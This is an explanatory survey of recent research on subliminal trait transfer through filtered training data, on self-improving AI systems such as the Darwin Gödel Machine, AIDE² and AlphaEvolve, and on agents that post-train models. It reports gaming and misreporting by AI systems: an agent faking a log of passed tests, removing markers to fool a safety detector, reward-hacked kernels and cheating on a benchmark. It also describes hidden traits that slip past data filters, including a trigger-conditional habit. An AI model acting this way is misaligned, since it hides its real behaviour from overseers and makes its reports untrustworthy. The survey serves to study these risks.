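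It also covers only one step from the shared starting point, whereas real training takes thousands. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that J changes as the weights move, so later steps may not follow the teacher. A larger d makes the teacher's outputs more distinctive, but the student may recover a smaller fraction of the change. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) examined 100 training runs of the small digit network and argues that the alignment lasts through many steps in that network. This is good evidence for the digit network, but it doesn't settle what happens in a large language model.

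Another gap is that most of the animal experiments give the teacher its preference through a system prompt, which doesn't change its weights, so d is zero. The theorem applies to these experiments only if the prompt affects the model's outputs in roughly the same way as some small change in its weights would. Researchers argued in 2026 about whether it does, among other questions.

### The dispute over low-rank training

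Training all the weights of a large model is expensive, so most of these experiments use a cheaper method called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It freezes each of the model's weight matrices, W₀, and learns a correction to it:

W = W₀ + (α/r) BA.

B is a tall matrix with r columns and A is a wide matrix with r rows, where r is the rank. The constant α controls the size of the correction. If W₀ has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it contains 16 million numbers, but A and B at rank 8 contain only 64,000 in total. At a lower rank, training can change the model in fewer directions.

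In June 2026, Nief and colleagues claimed that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA. They trained students at many ranks on 10,000 lists each, and repeated most experiments with six separately generated datasets. The effect was weak at very low ranks, peaked at rank 8 for cats and rank 64 for eagles, owls and wolves, and weakened again at higher ranks. It disappeared when they trained all the weights. If they were right, a developer could avoid the problem by not using LoRA.

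Feng and colleagues published a rebuttal in November. They noticed that Nief and colleagues had used one learning rate (the size of each training step) for every rank, although low ranks need a much larger one. When they tuned the learning rate for each rank, the rise and fall disappeared, and transfer declined steadily from rank 1. Full training did fail with 25,800 lists, with only 3% of answers naming the cat, but after a million lists a fully trained student named the owl in 86% of its answers. LoRA therefore isn't necessary for the effect, although it greatly reduces the data needed.

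They also found that restricting how much a student can change strengthens the transfer. At rank 128, a student trained on 10,000 lists never named the cat. With a penalty that kept its adapter weights small, it named the cat about 80% of the time. Feng and colleagues suggest that an unrestricted student can fit the lists in many ways, including by memorising them, whereas a restricted one has to find a simple change that explains them all. Becoming a model that loves cats may be the simplest such change. This would also explain why fresh lists help much more than repeating old ones. The result is a problem for developers, who often restrict training to stop a model from changing in unexpected ways.

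The rebuttal has its own weakness, because it reports each student at the learning rate that gave the most transfer. A developer would more likely choose the rate at which the student best predicts lists it hasn't seen. When Feng and colleagues chose the rate that way, preferences for cats and dolphins still transferred, but preferences for owls and dogs transferred very little at any rank. So ordinary training choices may often prevent the effect, but they can't be relied on to do so.

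Another finding by Nief and colleagues still stands, and it matters more for testing. They trained a student with a system prompt saying it was ChatGPT. The student named the wolf in 97.9% of its answers with that prompt and in 0.9% with Qwen's usual prompt. In students trained with Qwen's prompt, most of the effect depended on what the adapter did at the word "Qwen". A developer who tests a student with a different prompt from the one used in training could therefore miss a strong trait.

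### Steering vectors

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for how a teacher passes on a trait that comes only from its prompt. As a model reads, each layer turns every token into a long series of numbers, called activations. Researchers can often change a model's behaviour by adding the same fixed series, a steering vector, to these activations. Blank and colleagues measured how the cat prompt shifts the teacher's activations on average, and how training on the teacher's lists shifts the student's. The two shifts pointed in similar directions. For control students, whose teacher had a neutral prompt, the similarity stayed near 0.1 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

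Similar directions could be a coincidence, so the researchers intervened on both the teacher and the student. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it was writing its lists, students trained on those lists hardly acquired the trait. A teacher given the vector but no cat prompt still passed the trait on. In a trained student, undoing the shift along its own vector removed more than half of the trait. This is strong evidence that the vector accounts for much of the effect, but part remains unexplained, as the researchers acknowledge.

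Their account also explains why the teacher and student usually have to be the same model. A vector for "loves cats" makes a model write more about cats and also changes which numbers it chooses, in ways that depend on its weights. The filter removes the talk of cats but leaves the changed numbers. A student with the same weights can fit those numbers by learning the vector, but in another model they don't correspond to a love of cats. Blank and colleagues found some support for this. Steering OLMo, an open model from another developer, towards a trait made it worse at predicting the numbers that Qwen had written with the same trait.

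Feng and colleagues' results cast doubt on two of Blank and colleagues' conclusions. Blank and colleagues tested 16 animals and found that a preference passes to the student only if its steering vector works on the untrained model. The vectors for rabbits and frogs had no effect on Qwen2.5-7B, and neither preference transferred. But Feng and colleagues got both to transfer strongly into the same model at rank 1 with a tuned learning rate, so a weak steering vector is not good evidence that a trait won't transfer. Blank and colleagues also concluded that the effect needs an optimiser such as Adam, which gives every weight its own step size, but Feng and colleagues produced it with plain gradient descent after increasing the number of different lists to 100,000.

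In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) found that prompting was an unreliable way to give the teacher a trait. A prompted preference passed to the student in only one of the four models they tested, and a more complex message such as "AI is superior to humans" did not transfer. They got stronger results by adding a trained steering vector to the teacher. When Feng and colleagues repeated this, even full training on 10,000 lists passed on the preference. How much a student inherits therefore depends on both how the teacher got its trait and how the student trains.

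### Skills, conditional habits and neighbouring traits

An affection for owls is harmless and easy to produce with a prompt. Dubiński and colleagues tested whether more complex traits can also pass through unrelated data. In one test, they trained a teacher to count letters in a string of words. They then trained a student on the teacher's answers to 11,000 ordinary instructions, after removing anything about counting or spelling. The student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 44.1%, while a control student trained on the original model's answers scored 26.6%. When they restricted LoRA to one part of each layer, the student's accuracy reached 59.8%.

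They also tested a skill that the student lacked. They built a small network with random weights that turns four whole numbers into four others, and trained a teacher on 50,000 examples of its inputs and outputs. The teacher could then predict 92% of the variation in the network's outputs. The student saw only the teacher's word lists and its answers to ordinary instructions, with all digits removed, and it could predict 38%. A simple linear formula fitted directly to the examples predicts 27%, so the student had learned something about the network's more complicated behaviour. A person reading the word lists would be unlikely to find the function in them.

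This worked only if the student trained on the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely next tokens. A student that trained on the teacher's text alone learned to reply with four numbers, but its predictions were worthless. Developers who own the teacher often train students on its probabilities, as Google did for Gemma 3, and these can evidently pass on things that nobody intended.

A steering vector doesn't fully reproduce this skill. The best one that Dubiński and colleagues could find did as well as the student on familiar inputs, but on unfamiliar ones it predicted 11% of the variation, compared with the student's 29%. Blank and colleagues' account may describe simple preferences well but leave out part of what happens with skills.

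In a third test, the teacher answered in French whenever a question contained a woman's name and in English otherwise. Dubiński and colleagues trained a student on about 90,000 of the teacher's number lists. The student used French for 23.5% of the questions with a woman's name and none of those with a man's name. An evaluator whose questions included no women's names would have found nothing unusual. Bad behavior that appears only in rare circumstances would be harder to find, but the experiment shows only that a simple condition can transfer.

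The student may also acquire a trait that is only close to the teacher's. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) gave each teacher one of 30 preferences, such as a favourite colour, city or animal, and measured how the probability of all 30 changed in the student. They repeated this under 30 conditions, using five models and training data made up of numbers, random words, chemical symbols, maths solutions or code. In 678 of the 900 cases, some other preference gained more than the teacher's own. For example, students of a teacher that loved emerald could shift more towards green than towards emerald. In 508 cases, at least one preference from the same group as the teacher's, such as another shade of green, gained more than the teacher's own.

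The measure is relative, so it can make a large gain in a very rare answer look important, but the pattern remained when Zhao and Zhong used the final probabilities instead. Counting only exact matches can therefore underestimate the effect. Nief and colleagues noticed the same problem in their data, where students of teachers that preferred wolves often chose the wolverine, which did not count as a match.

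### Reading the trait out of the data

If a prompt gave the teacher its trait, the training data contains enough information, in principle, to recover that prompt. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, show this with the same divergence that appears in the distillation objective. Let s* be the teacher's hidden prompt and s any other prompt. If the untrained model tries to predict the teacher's lists with prompt s in place, its expected penalty is

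entropy of the teacher's replies + KL( replies under s* ‖ replies under s ).

The entropy doesn't depend on s, and the divergence is zero when s is the hidden prompt, so no other prompt can make the data easier to predict. To find out what a dataset would teach, one can therefore look for the prompt that makes the dataset easiest to predict.

No one can try every possible prompt, so Hu and colleagues search in two stages. They first replace the prompt with a block of adjustable numbers and train those on the data. They then ask the model to repeat its system prompt, which makes it put the numbers into words. Its answers are often useless, so they build the text one sentence at a time and keep the sentences that best predict the data.

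In 18 of 20 runs on number lists, the recovered prompt named the right animal. One prompt for the cat data began by describing an enthusiastic assistant "with a profound love for cats". Seven other prompt-search methods never produced a prompt that named the animal, and an eighth did so in seven runs.

The method also found traits in data that had not affected the student. In some of those cases, the trait appeared after a change in training, such as training only the part of the model that turns tokens into numbers. A developer who tests a student and finds no trait has therefore not shown that the data is clean, because a student trained differently on the same data could still acquire one.

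This is the most promising check on the data itself, but researchers have mostly tested it on easy cases, where a short prompt had produced the trait and a short text could describe it. It was less reliable when a steering vector had produced the trait, and it is unclear how it would describe a skill such as imitating a random network. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for the trait in the weights of a trained student. It reports that this identifies the trait of nearly every student, but the check is only possible after training.

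### Other model families and mixed data

Traits can pass between unrelated models, but the effect is weak when the training data consists of numbers. Feng and colleagues trained a Llama model and a Qwen model on the same million number lists, generated by a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats. The Llama model named the cat in none of 1,000 answers before training and in a few percent afterwards, compared with 57 to 80% for the trained Qwen student.

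Traits pass between model families more easily through ordinary language. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, found that filtered answers to everyday instructions could pass a liking for a country, a religion or a politician to several other model families, and that the share of affected examples mattered more than their number. Part of the reason seems to be that the filter missed some faint clues. Feng and colleagues found a word such as "grace" or "reverence" in about one in 200 examples of the data meant to favour Catholicism. When they filtered similar data with a stronger model, students trained on the remaining examples named Catholicism about half as often. This result comes from a single run at the lowest rank, but it suggests that a better filter helps when the signal lies partly in the meaning of the text.

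Real training sets mix data from many sources, and mixing in clean answers weakened the effect in tests by Feng and colleagues. Hu and colleagues could still identify the hidden trait in mixed data whenever the mixture changed the student's behaviour. These experiments are much simpler than a commercial pipeline with several teachers and long reinforcement learning, so they don't show how often unwanted traits pass between models in practice.

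Teachers and students nevertheless often share a base model. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, R1 and the models between them all started from the same one. Nobody has reported that an unwanted trait passed along this chain, but the shared base model made transfer easier. R1's six small students were built on Qwen and Llama models, so they were probably less susceptible to the kind of signal found in number lists.

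### What filtering can and cannot guarantee

A filter can guarantee that the data doesn't contain anything the filter reliably detects. Removing every reply that contains a letter ensures that no list mentions an owl, and running each program against good tests ensures that the student doesn't learn from code that fails them. Subliminal learning doesn't reduce these benefits.

A filter that judges examples one at a time can miss a pattern spread thinly over all of them. Suppose a biased teacher begins 11% of its numbers with a 7, and an unbiased one 10%. In a list of ten numbers, the average difference is only 0.1 sevens, so no single list looks suspicious. In 10,000 lists, the biased teacher writes about 11,000 such numbers instead of 10,000, and that gap is more than ten times the variation expected by chance. Someone with the same number of lists from the unbiased teacher could easily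 see that the two datasets differ. They still wouldn't know that the difference will make one particular student prefer owls, and a harmless change in the teacher's prompt could produce a difference just as large.

A teacher can pass on a trait through its choice of words alone, so fixing the meaning of the text doesn't prevent the transfer either. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), Gisler, He and Qiu had a teacher that preferred dolphins paraphrase existing texts, then trained students on the paraphrases that passed a strict check for faithfulness to the originals. The students' preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the texts had nothing to do with dolphins, and by 18.1 points when the texts contradicted the preference.

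A developer also cannot certify a dataset once and then treat it as safe for every student model. The same number lists can leave a fully trained Qwen model almost unchanged, give a rank-1 copy of it a preference for cats, and barely affect a Llama model. Any assurance of safety has to cover the student's starting weights and training method, the data, and the teacher. The teacher matters because a developer who knows which model wrote the data can test that model directly for traits that a filter would miss.

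## Systems that write their own exercises, training data or code

DeepSeek's engineers chose the questions that R1-Zero practised on and planned every handover from one model to the next. Since 2025, researchers have built systems that take over some of these decisions. One invents its own exercises, another writes its own training data, and others rewrite software, including the code they run in. All have produced measurable gains, but people still decided how to grade the results, and each system's progress depended heavily on that choice.

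### Inventing exercises: Absolute Zero

Reinforcement learning with a verifiable reward needs a large supply of problems, which people usually collect. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had a model write the problems instead. The model first acts as the proposer and writes a short Python program and an input, and a computer runs the program to find the output. The model then acts as the solver, which sees part of this material and has to work out the rest.

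In an invented example, a program doubles a number and adds one, so an input of 3 gives an output of 7. In one kind of exercise, the solver sees the program and the 3 and predicts the 7. In another, it sees the program and the 7 and looks for an input that produces it. In a third, it sees several input-output pairs and a short description, and writes a program that must also work on pairs it hasn't seen. Python can check all three kinds of answer, so no person or model has to judge them.

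The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. The proposer's reward depends on the share of attempts, s, on which the solver succeeds:

r = 0 if s = 0 or s = 1, and r = 1 − s otherwise.

If the solver gets 2 of 8 attempts right, its success rate s is 0.25 and the proposer's reward is 0.75. If it gets 7 right, the reward is 0.125. The reward is zero for a problem that the solver always or never solves, because the solver has little to learn from it.

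The formula may seem to favour problems that are almost impossible, since one success in eight earns 0.875. But the solver usually fails all eight attempts at such a problem, and then the proposer gets nothing. If the solver's true chance of success is p, the proposer's average reward over n attempts is

(1 − p) − (1 − p)ⁿ,

where the second term removes the cases in which every attempt fails. With eight attempts, this peaks at 0.65 when p is about 26%, and it is only 0.07 when p is 1%. The proposer therefore does best with problems that the solver gets right about a quarter of the time. As the solver improves, old problems become too easy and the proposer has to write harder ones.

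Training started from a single example, a program that returns its input unchanged. After that, each prompt to the proposer included a few of its earlier problems and an instruction to write something different. A filter rejected programs that crashed, used forbidden software packages or gave different outputs when run twice.

The researchers tested the models on three coding benchmarks and six maths benchmarks. Each score below is the mean of a model's average coding score and its average maths score.

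| Starting model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 Coder 3B | 35.0 | 40.7 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 7B | 40.2 | 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 14B | 40.1 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 39.8 | 46.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0 | 19.2 |

At the 7B scale, problems that a model writes for itself seem able to replace ones collected by people, but there isn't clear evidence that they are better. Zhao and colleagues stress that their 7B coding model scored 50.4, above the previous best of 48.6 for a model of its size, which came from training on 57,000 collected problems. However, the model that scored 48.6 started from the ordinary Qwen model, and Absolute Zero reached only 46.8 from the same starting point. Among other models that started from the coding version, the best score was 44.3. Models trained on large collections of maths problems also remained ahead in maths.

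Training the 7B model to propose better problems accounted for only 1.4 of the 7.0 points gained. When the researchers trained it only to solve problems, not to propose them, it still reached 45.4.

On tests that resembled the exercises, the smallest model stopped improving after about 200 training steps. The 7B and 14B models continued to improve, and the published runs don't show where they would level off. The three kinds of exercise, the reward formula, the training algorithm and the Python checker stayed fixed. "Zero data" describes only this last stage of training, since the base models had already learned from an enormous amount of human text.

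Zhao and colleagues report several instances of disturbing reasoning, all from the Llama model. In one, which they call an "uh-oh moment", the model wrote that its aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". A few strange sentences from a small model are weak evidence that it had this goal, but they do show a gap in the training. Python checked the answers, so the model could write almost anything in its reasoning without losing reward.

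### Writing training data: SEAL

In Absolute Zero, engineers decided how the model would learn from its exercises. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, gave a model some control over that too. Their system, SEAL, writes material for its own training and earns a reward if the training helps. In the main experiment, Qwen2.5-7B had to learn facts from short passages so it could answer questions without rereading them.

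1. The model reads a passage and writes five lists of implications, which the researchers call self-edits.
2. The researchers train a separate copy of the model on each list, using LoRA to keep the cost down.
3. Each copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. The researchers keep the list that led to the best answers, and train the original model to write lists like it.

One round used 50 passages, with five lists per passage and three training runs per list. That made 750 small training jobs, and the round took about six hours on two Nvidia H100 chips. The improved model then had to write new lists for the next round, because a list that helped the old model might not help the new one.

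After two rounds, the researchers tested SEAL on 200 new passages with 974 questions. They compared it with the same model trained on other material, including implications written by OpenAI's much larger GPT-4.1. In one version of the test they trained a fresh copy for each passage, and in the other they trained one copy on all 200.

| Training material | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
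|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the original model's implications | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and GPT-4.1's implications | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passage and SEAL's implications | 47.0% | 43.8% |

In the first column, SEAL leads GPT-4.1 by 0.7 percentage points, or about seven questions, which could easily be chance. Its lead in the second column is larger. Both results show that a small model can learn to write training data that works about as well for it as data from a much stronger model.

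The comparison depends heavily on the instruction, though. Zweiger and colleagues tried asking the original model to rewrite each passage in a few different ways instead of listing implications. This gave 49.4% without reinforcement learning, which is better than SEAL's headline result. GPT-4.1 might also have done better with a different instruction. Reinforcement learning still helped with every instruction they tried, as these single-passage scores show.

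| Instruction to the model | Before | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| List implications | 39.7% | 43.7% | 47.0% |
| Write a long list of implications | 49.3% | 52.4% | 51.8% |
| Write a very long list of implications | 45.0% | 51.5% | 52.1% |
| Rewrite the passage | 49.4% | 55.3% | 55.6% |
| Turn it into questions and answers | 37.3% | 42.8% | 48.7% |

With three of the five instructions, nearly all the gain came in the first round. With the instruction used for the main result, the researchers report diminishing returns after the second round. They suggest that the model quickly settles on breaking a passage into a list of simple facts, and then has little left to learn about writing such lists.

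A second experiment gave a small Llama model visual puzzles from ARC, a benchmark that tests whether a system can infer a rule from a few examples. The model chose its own training settings, such as the learning rate, and how to vary the examples before training on them. Its choices led to a correct answer in 72.5% of attempts, compared with 20% before reinforcement learning. But the test had only eight puzzles, with five attempts at each. The researchers had picked all eight because a configuration designed by people could solve them, so the model was still worse than people at setting up its own training.

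SEAL's updates also cause models to forget. When one model was trained on a series of passages and retested after each update, its accuracy on the earlier passages gradually fell. Every update changes weights that may hold older knowledge, and nothing in SEAL's reward discourages this. The model's performance didn't collapse, but a system meant to keep learning would need to retain much more of what it had learned.

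*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that SEAL can choose only training data and settings, while the method of updating the weights is fixed. The questions used for the reward are also fixed and came with correct answers. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write its own questions, which would let it learn from any text. But this would remove the main outside check, since the model could then reward itself for misreading a passage.

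### Rewriting the scaffold: the Darwin Gödel Machine

In the 2000s, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a hypothetical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are practically impossible for a language model, because nobody can prove, for instance, that a new search tool will make it better at fixing bugs. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a coding benchmark. The system changes its own code, tests the new version on the benchmark, and uses the result to decide which versions to develop further.

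The code is the scaffold of a coding agent. At first, the agent had only a tool for running commands and a basic file editor. The system works in rounds and keeps an archive of agents, which began with this one.

1. The system picks a parent from the archive. Agents with high scores and few children have a better chance, but every agent has some chance.
2. A model reads the records of the parent's benchmark attempts and proposes one new feature.
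3. The parent adds the feature to a copy of its own code, which becomes a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts ten coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it enters the archive, and the more promising agents go on to larger tests.

The system ran for 80 rounds on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems from open-source Python projects, and its best score rose from 20% to 50%. It had learned, among other things, to replace a single passage in a file instead of the whole file, and to make several attempts and have a model choose the best one. In a separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks used during the search.

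On the full Polyglot benchmark, the gain was smaller, from 14.2% to 30.7%, probably because the agent was chosen for scoring best among many on 50 tasks, and part of that score was luck. The SWE-bench result may be inflated in a similar way, but much of the improvement appears to be real. The agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the original agent's score. The agent developed on Polyglot improved less on SWE-bench, scoring 24.5% against the original agent's 20%. The search used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the new scaffold also raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's SWE-bench score from 19% to 59.5%.

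None of this shows that one round of improvement makes the next more productive. Zhang and colleagues tested that by comparing their full system, in which improved agents made further modifications, with a version in which the original agent made every modification. Agents in the second version improved at first, but the gains soon tapered off, and the full system did better. This is good evidence that the improved agents were also better at improving agents, although the original agent was deliberately simple and therefore easy to outperform.

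They also removed the archive, so that the system always modified its latest version. One bad change then made later improvements harder. In the full system, the best SWE-bench agent's lineage included two versions that scored below their parents, at rounds 4 and 56. A rule that kept only immediate improvements would have abandoned that lineage.

Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* reports that the system also faked evidence of success. One agent wrote a log showing that its code had passed unit tests, though it had never run them. The log became part of the text the agent was working from, so the agent continued as if its code had passed. The researchers then asked the system to reduce such false claims, and scored it with a detector that relied on markers in the agent's records. In some cases the system got a good score by removing the markers, even though its instructions forbade this.

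The faked log could have been an ordinary error, since language models often describe actions they haven't taken. Removing the markers is more worrying because it is reward hacking directed at a safety check. The researchers could find the removal because the archive records every change to the code. They found no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour in their agents, but a clean report from a detector is much less reassuring when the agent can disable that detector.

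The underlying models, the benchmarks, and the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive all stayed fixed. Zhang and colleagues considered letting the system train new models but left this for later because of the cost. Other agents have since run whole training jobs. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks. Its best agent roughly matched the best open-source agent whose score the benchmark's team had reproduced, but remained behind the best commercial agents. The researchers don't know whether a longer run would have closed the gap.

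### Speeding up training: AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which also appeared in 2025, uses a similar search to improve other programs. Google's Gemini models propose the changes, and some of the programs help train Gemini models. A current model can therefore make its successor cheaper to train without changing its own code.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes the loop. The system keeps a collection of programs that attempt the same task. A language model modifies some of the better ones, an evaluator runs and scores the new versions, and the process repeats. Keeping only the highest scorers could soon make the programs nearly identical. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), the system therefore also preserves variety, for example by considering a program's length and complexity as well as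 its score.

The best-known result is a faster kernel, a small program that carries out one operation on a chip. This kernel multiplies large matrices by cutting them into tiles that fit into the chip's fast memory, and the best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices. AlphaEvolve searched for a better rule for choosing the tile size. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in *AlphaEvolve* (2025) that the kernel ran 23% faster on average with the new rule than with the one engineers had written, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

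Making the kernel 23% faster shortened training by only 1% because the kernel is a small part of training. A program that runs 23% faster takes about 19% less time (1 − 1/1.23 ≈ 0.19), so the kernel must have accounted for about 5% of the training time. Even if it took no time, training would be only about 5% shorter. A second 23% speed-up of the same kernel would save about 0.8%, and a third would save even less. Gains from any one component level off, so large savings require improvements to many components.

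Saving one percent of a very expensive training run can be worth a lot of money, but making a run slightly cheaper is far from designing a better model. The figure also comes from Google itself. Outsiders have tested the general method more than this particular claim. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system of the same type, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmark problems. This makes it more plausible that such searches work, but it can't confirm how much time Google saved in training Gemini.

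AlphaEvolve also needs people to describe the problem, supply a starting program and write the evaluator, all of which stay fixed during a run, along with the model's weights. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics spent many months finding hidden constraints and adjusting how they scored solutions before the system reliably moved towards valid ones. A kernel is an easier case because its speed is simple to measure, which may be one reason this kind of search was applied to AI training early.

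### Later systems and AIDE²

Some later systems made more of the search adjustable. When choosing parents, the Darwin Gödel Machine favours agents that score well themselves, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor described in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), favours agents whose descendants score well. Under the second rule, an agent that solves 30% of its tasks but has children that solve 45% could be a better parent than one that solves 40% but has weak children. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that another system, Hyperagents, can also edit the procedure that proposes modifications.

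The most ambitious claim of 2026 is that AIDE², a system from the company Weco, improved an agent that does AI research (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, 2026). The agent's tasks include training models, designing algorithms and improving other agents' scaffolds. Weco's product repeatedly rewrites a customer's code to improve a chosen measure.

AIDE² has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent works on each task until it has used up a fixed budget. It sees a public score as it works, but the system grades its final solution on data the agent hasn't seen. In the outer loop, a second agent reads these grades and rewrites the first agent's code. The system keeps the rewrite only if the average grade rises. Without a fixed budget, an agent could get a better grade simply by using more resources.

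AIDE² started with a stripped-down version of Weco's older research agent. In eight days, it tried 99 rewrites and kept seven, which raised the agent's grade from 0.703 to 0.778. For comparison, Weco's production agent, which its engineers had developed over two years, scored 0.749. About a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had improved the public score, so grading on hidden data kept out many changes that a simpler test would have accepted.

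The seven accepted changes raised the grade by about 0.011 each on average. The researchers treat differences of up to about 0.007 as noise, so some of the gains may be due to chance. Four benchmarks that played no part in the selection provide better evidence. Higher scores are better in every row, and the columns "Step 47" and "Step 85" show the best agents at those points in the run.

| Benchmark | Starting agent | Step 47 | Step 85 | Production agent |
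|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (programming contests) | 1,536 | 1,713 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| MLE-Bench (machine-learning competitions) | 0.678 | 0.730 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| FML-Bench (machine-learning research code) | 15.0% | 19.7% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| WeatherBench 2 (weather forecasting) | 0.262 | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

The final agent clearly improved on the starting agent, but its advantage over the production agent is less consistent. The two are effectively tied on FML-Bench, and the gap on MLE-Bench is about the size of the statistical error. The weather result is striking, but it comes from one task with three runs per agent, and the production agent's results varied widely. On ALE-Bench, the production agent did no better than the stripped-down agent, so its two years of engineering had evidently not addressed that kind of problem. Scores on three of the four benchmarks also improved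 little or not at all after step 47.

Much of the improvement seems to come from better use of the budget. The starting agent put the full history of its attempts into every prompt, so its prompts grew longer and more expensive. The final agent uses a short summary instead, which made its prompts about 50 times shorter on two of the benchmarks by the end of a run. It also switches regularly between five general approaches rather than always refining its best solution. AIDE² found these ideas without anyone suggesting them, though engineers already use them and the production agent's prompts were also much shorter than the starting agent's.

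Srikanth and colleagues also measured reward hacking, using kernels that looked fast when tested alone but lost at least half of their speed-up, or crashed, when used to train a real model. The rate was 55% for the starting agent, 32% for the final one and 39% for the production agent. The test had only 38 cases, so the final and production agents differed by about three cases. The search hadn't selected for less reward hacking, and the researchers can't say which rewrites reduced it.

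One of the final agent's changes shows that it could influence its own grading to some extent. A scoring script for one task crashed on every test case if any single case failed, and the agent added a patch that prevented this. The patch was a legitimate repair and may explain part of the higher grade on the selection tasks, but an agent that can repair its grader might also be able to weaken it.

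No independent replication of AIDE² appears to have been published. All five authors work at Weco, and the company built the starting agent, the baseline and the selection tasks. The four outside benchmarks make the result more credible, but Weco ran those tests too.

In the eight-day run, the production agent made all 99 rewrites using Claude Opus 4.7, while the agents it rewrote used Gemini 3 Flash. The improved agent did not run the next round, although the paper's title suggests that it did. The two models, the tasks and the rule for accepting a rewrite stayed fixed.

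The researchers tested the missing step in a separate "ignition test". They started from the step-47 agent and ran the outer loop for 50 more steps, three times with that agent writing the rewrites and three times with the production agent. The final grades averaged 0.780 with the step-47 agent and 0.782 with the production agent. Runs with the step-47 agent got close to their final grade after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the production agent, but the results varied too much for the researchers to call either agent better. The Darwin Gödel Machine's improved agents had beaten a deliberately simple agent at making further improvements. Weco's result leaves open whether an improved agent can also beat one that engineers have spent years refining, and the researchers say it would be prohibitively expensive to do enough runs to find out.

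## Agents that train a model from start to finish

AIDE² and the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrote the code around a model without changing its weights. An agent can also train a base model itself by finding data, writing and running the training software, and fixing whatever breaks. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, March 2026) is the main test of this ability. The best agent closed a little over a third of the gap between the base models and the versions their developers had released, and several agents cheated. Later agents have done much better, at least on the narrow tasks in the benchmark.

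### The task

Each run pairs one of four small base models with one of seven target benchmarks. The models have between 1.7 and 4 billion weights and come from Alibaba, Google and Hugging Face. The benchmarks cover competition maths (AIME 2025), school arithmetic (GSM8K), graduate-level science (GPQA), Python programming (HumanEval), creative writing (ArenaHard), health advice (HealthBench) and function calling (BFCL), which requires turning a request into a correctly written command for a given piece of software.

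The agent gets one Nvidia H100 chip, ten hours and access to the internet. It receives no starter code, training data or recommended settings, and nobody steps in during the run. It can train on any data except the test questions, use any method and test its model along the way. It must not change the evaluation code or train any model except the one supplied. A full evaluation covers all 28 pairs and produces 28 separately trained models.

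In one published log, Claude Opus 4.5 trained Google's Gemma 3 4B for the HumanEval coding test. The agent first tested the base model on 20 problems, and the model solved none. The agent then searched the web for coding data and wrote a filter to remove examples containing function names from the test. Its first training run used 203,178 examples and hit a time limit after almost six hours, 38% of the way through. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples and trained again. When the evaluation crashed, the agent found that a configuration file was missing and downloaded it. The model now solved 28.7% of 150 problems. With 48 minutes left, the agent started one more run with up to 30,000 examples, which raised the score to 37.3%. The agent's Opus usage cost $4.62.

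To get an overall score, Rank and colleagues average the results over the four base models and weight each benchmark in proportion to

1 / (official score − base score).

The official score is that of the instruction-tuned model, the usable assistant that the developer made from the same base model. With these benchmark weights, reaching the official score on any one benchmark adds about 6.2 points to the overall score. Reaching it on all seven raises the overall score from 7.5% to 51.1%.

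### What the agents achieved

The best agent in March, Claude Opus 4.6 running in Anthropic's Claude Code scaffold, scored 23.2%. In the abstract of its later conference version, *PostTrainBench* reports 27.9% for the best agent. *TrainExplorer* (2026) lists a later public result of 36.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex scaffold. The table compares these agents with the official models and with the base models, which the researchers also tested with a few worked examples in the prompt. All scores are percentages.

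| Benchmark | Base | Base with examples | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Official |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 29.2 |
| ArenaHard | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 26.4 | 70.2 |
| BFCL | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 94.4 | 85.0 |
| GPQA | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 30.1 | 36.2 |
| GSM8K | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 69.5 | 87.0 |
| HealthBench | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 27.4 | 43.3 |
| HumanEval | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 64.0 | 71.5 |
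| Overall | 7.5 | 18.1 | 23.2 | 36.2 | 51.1 |

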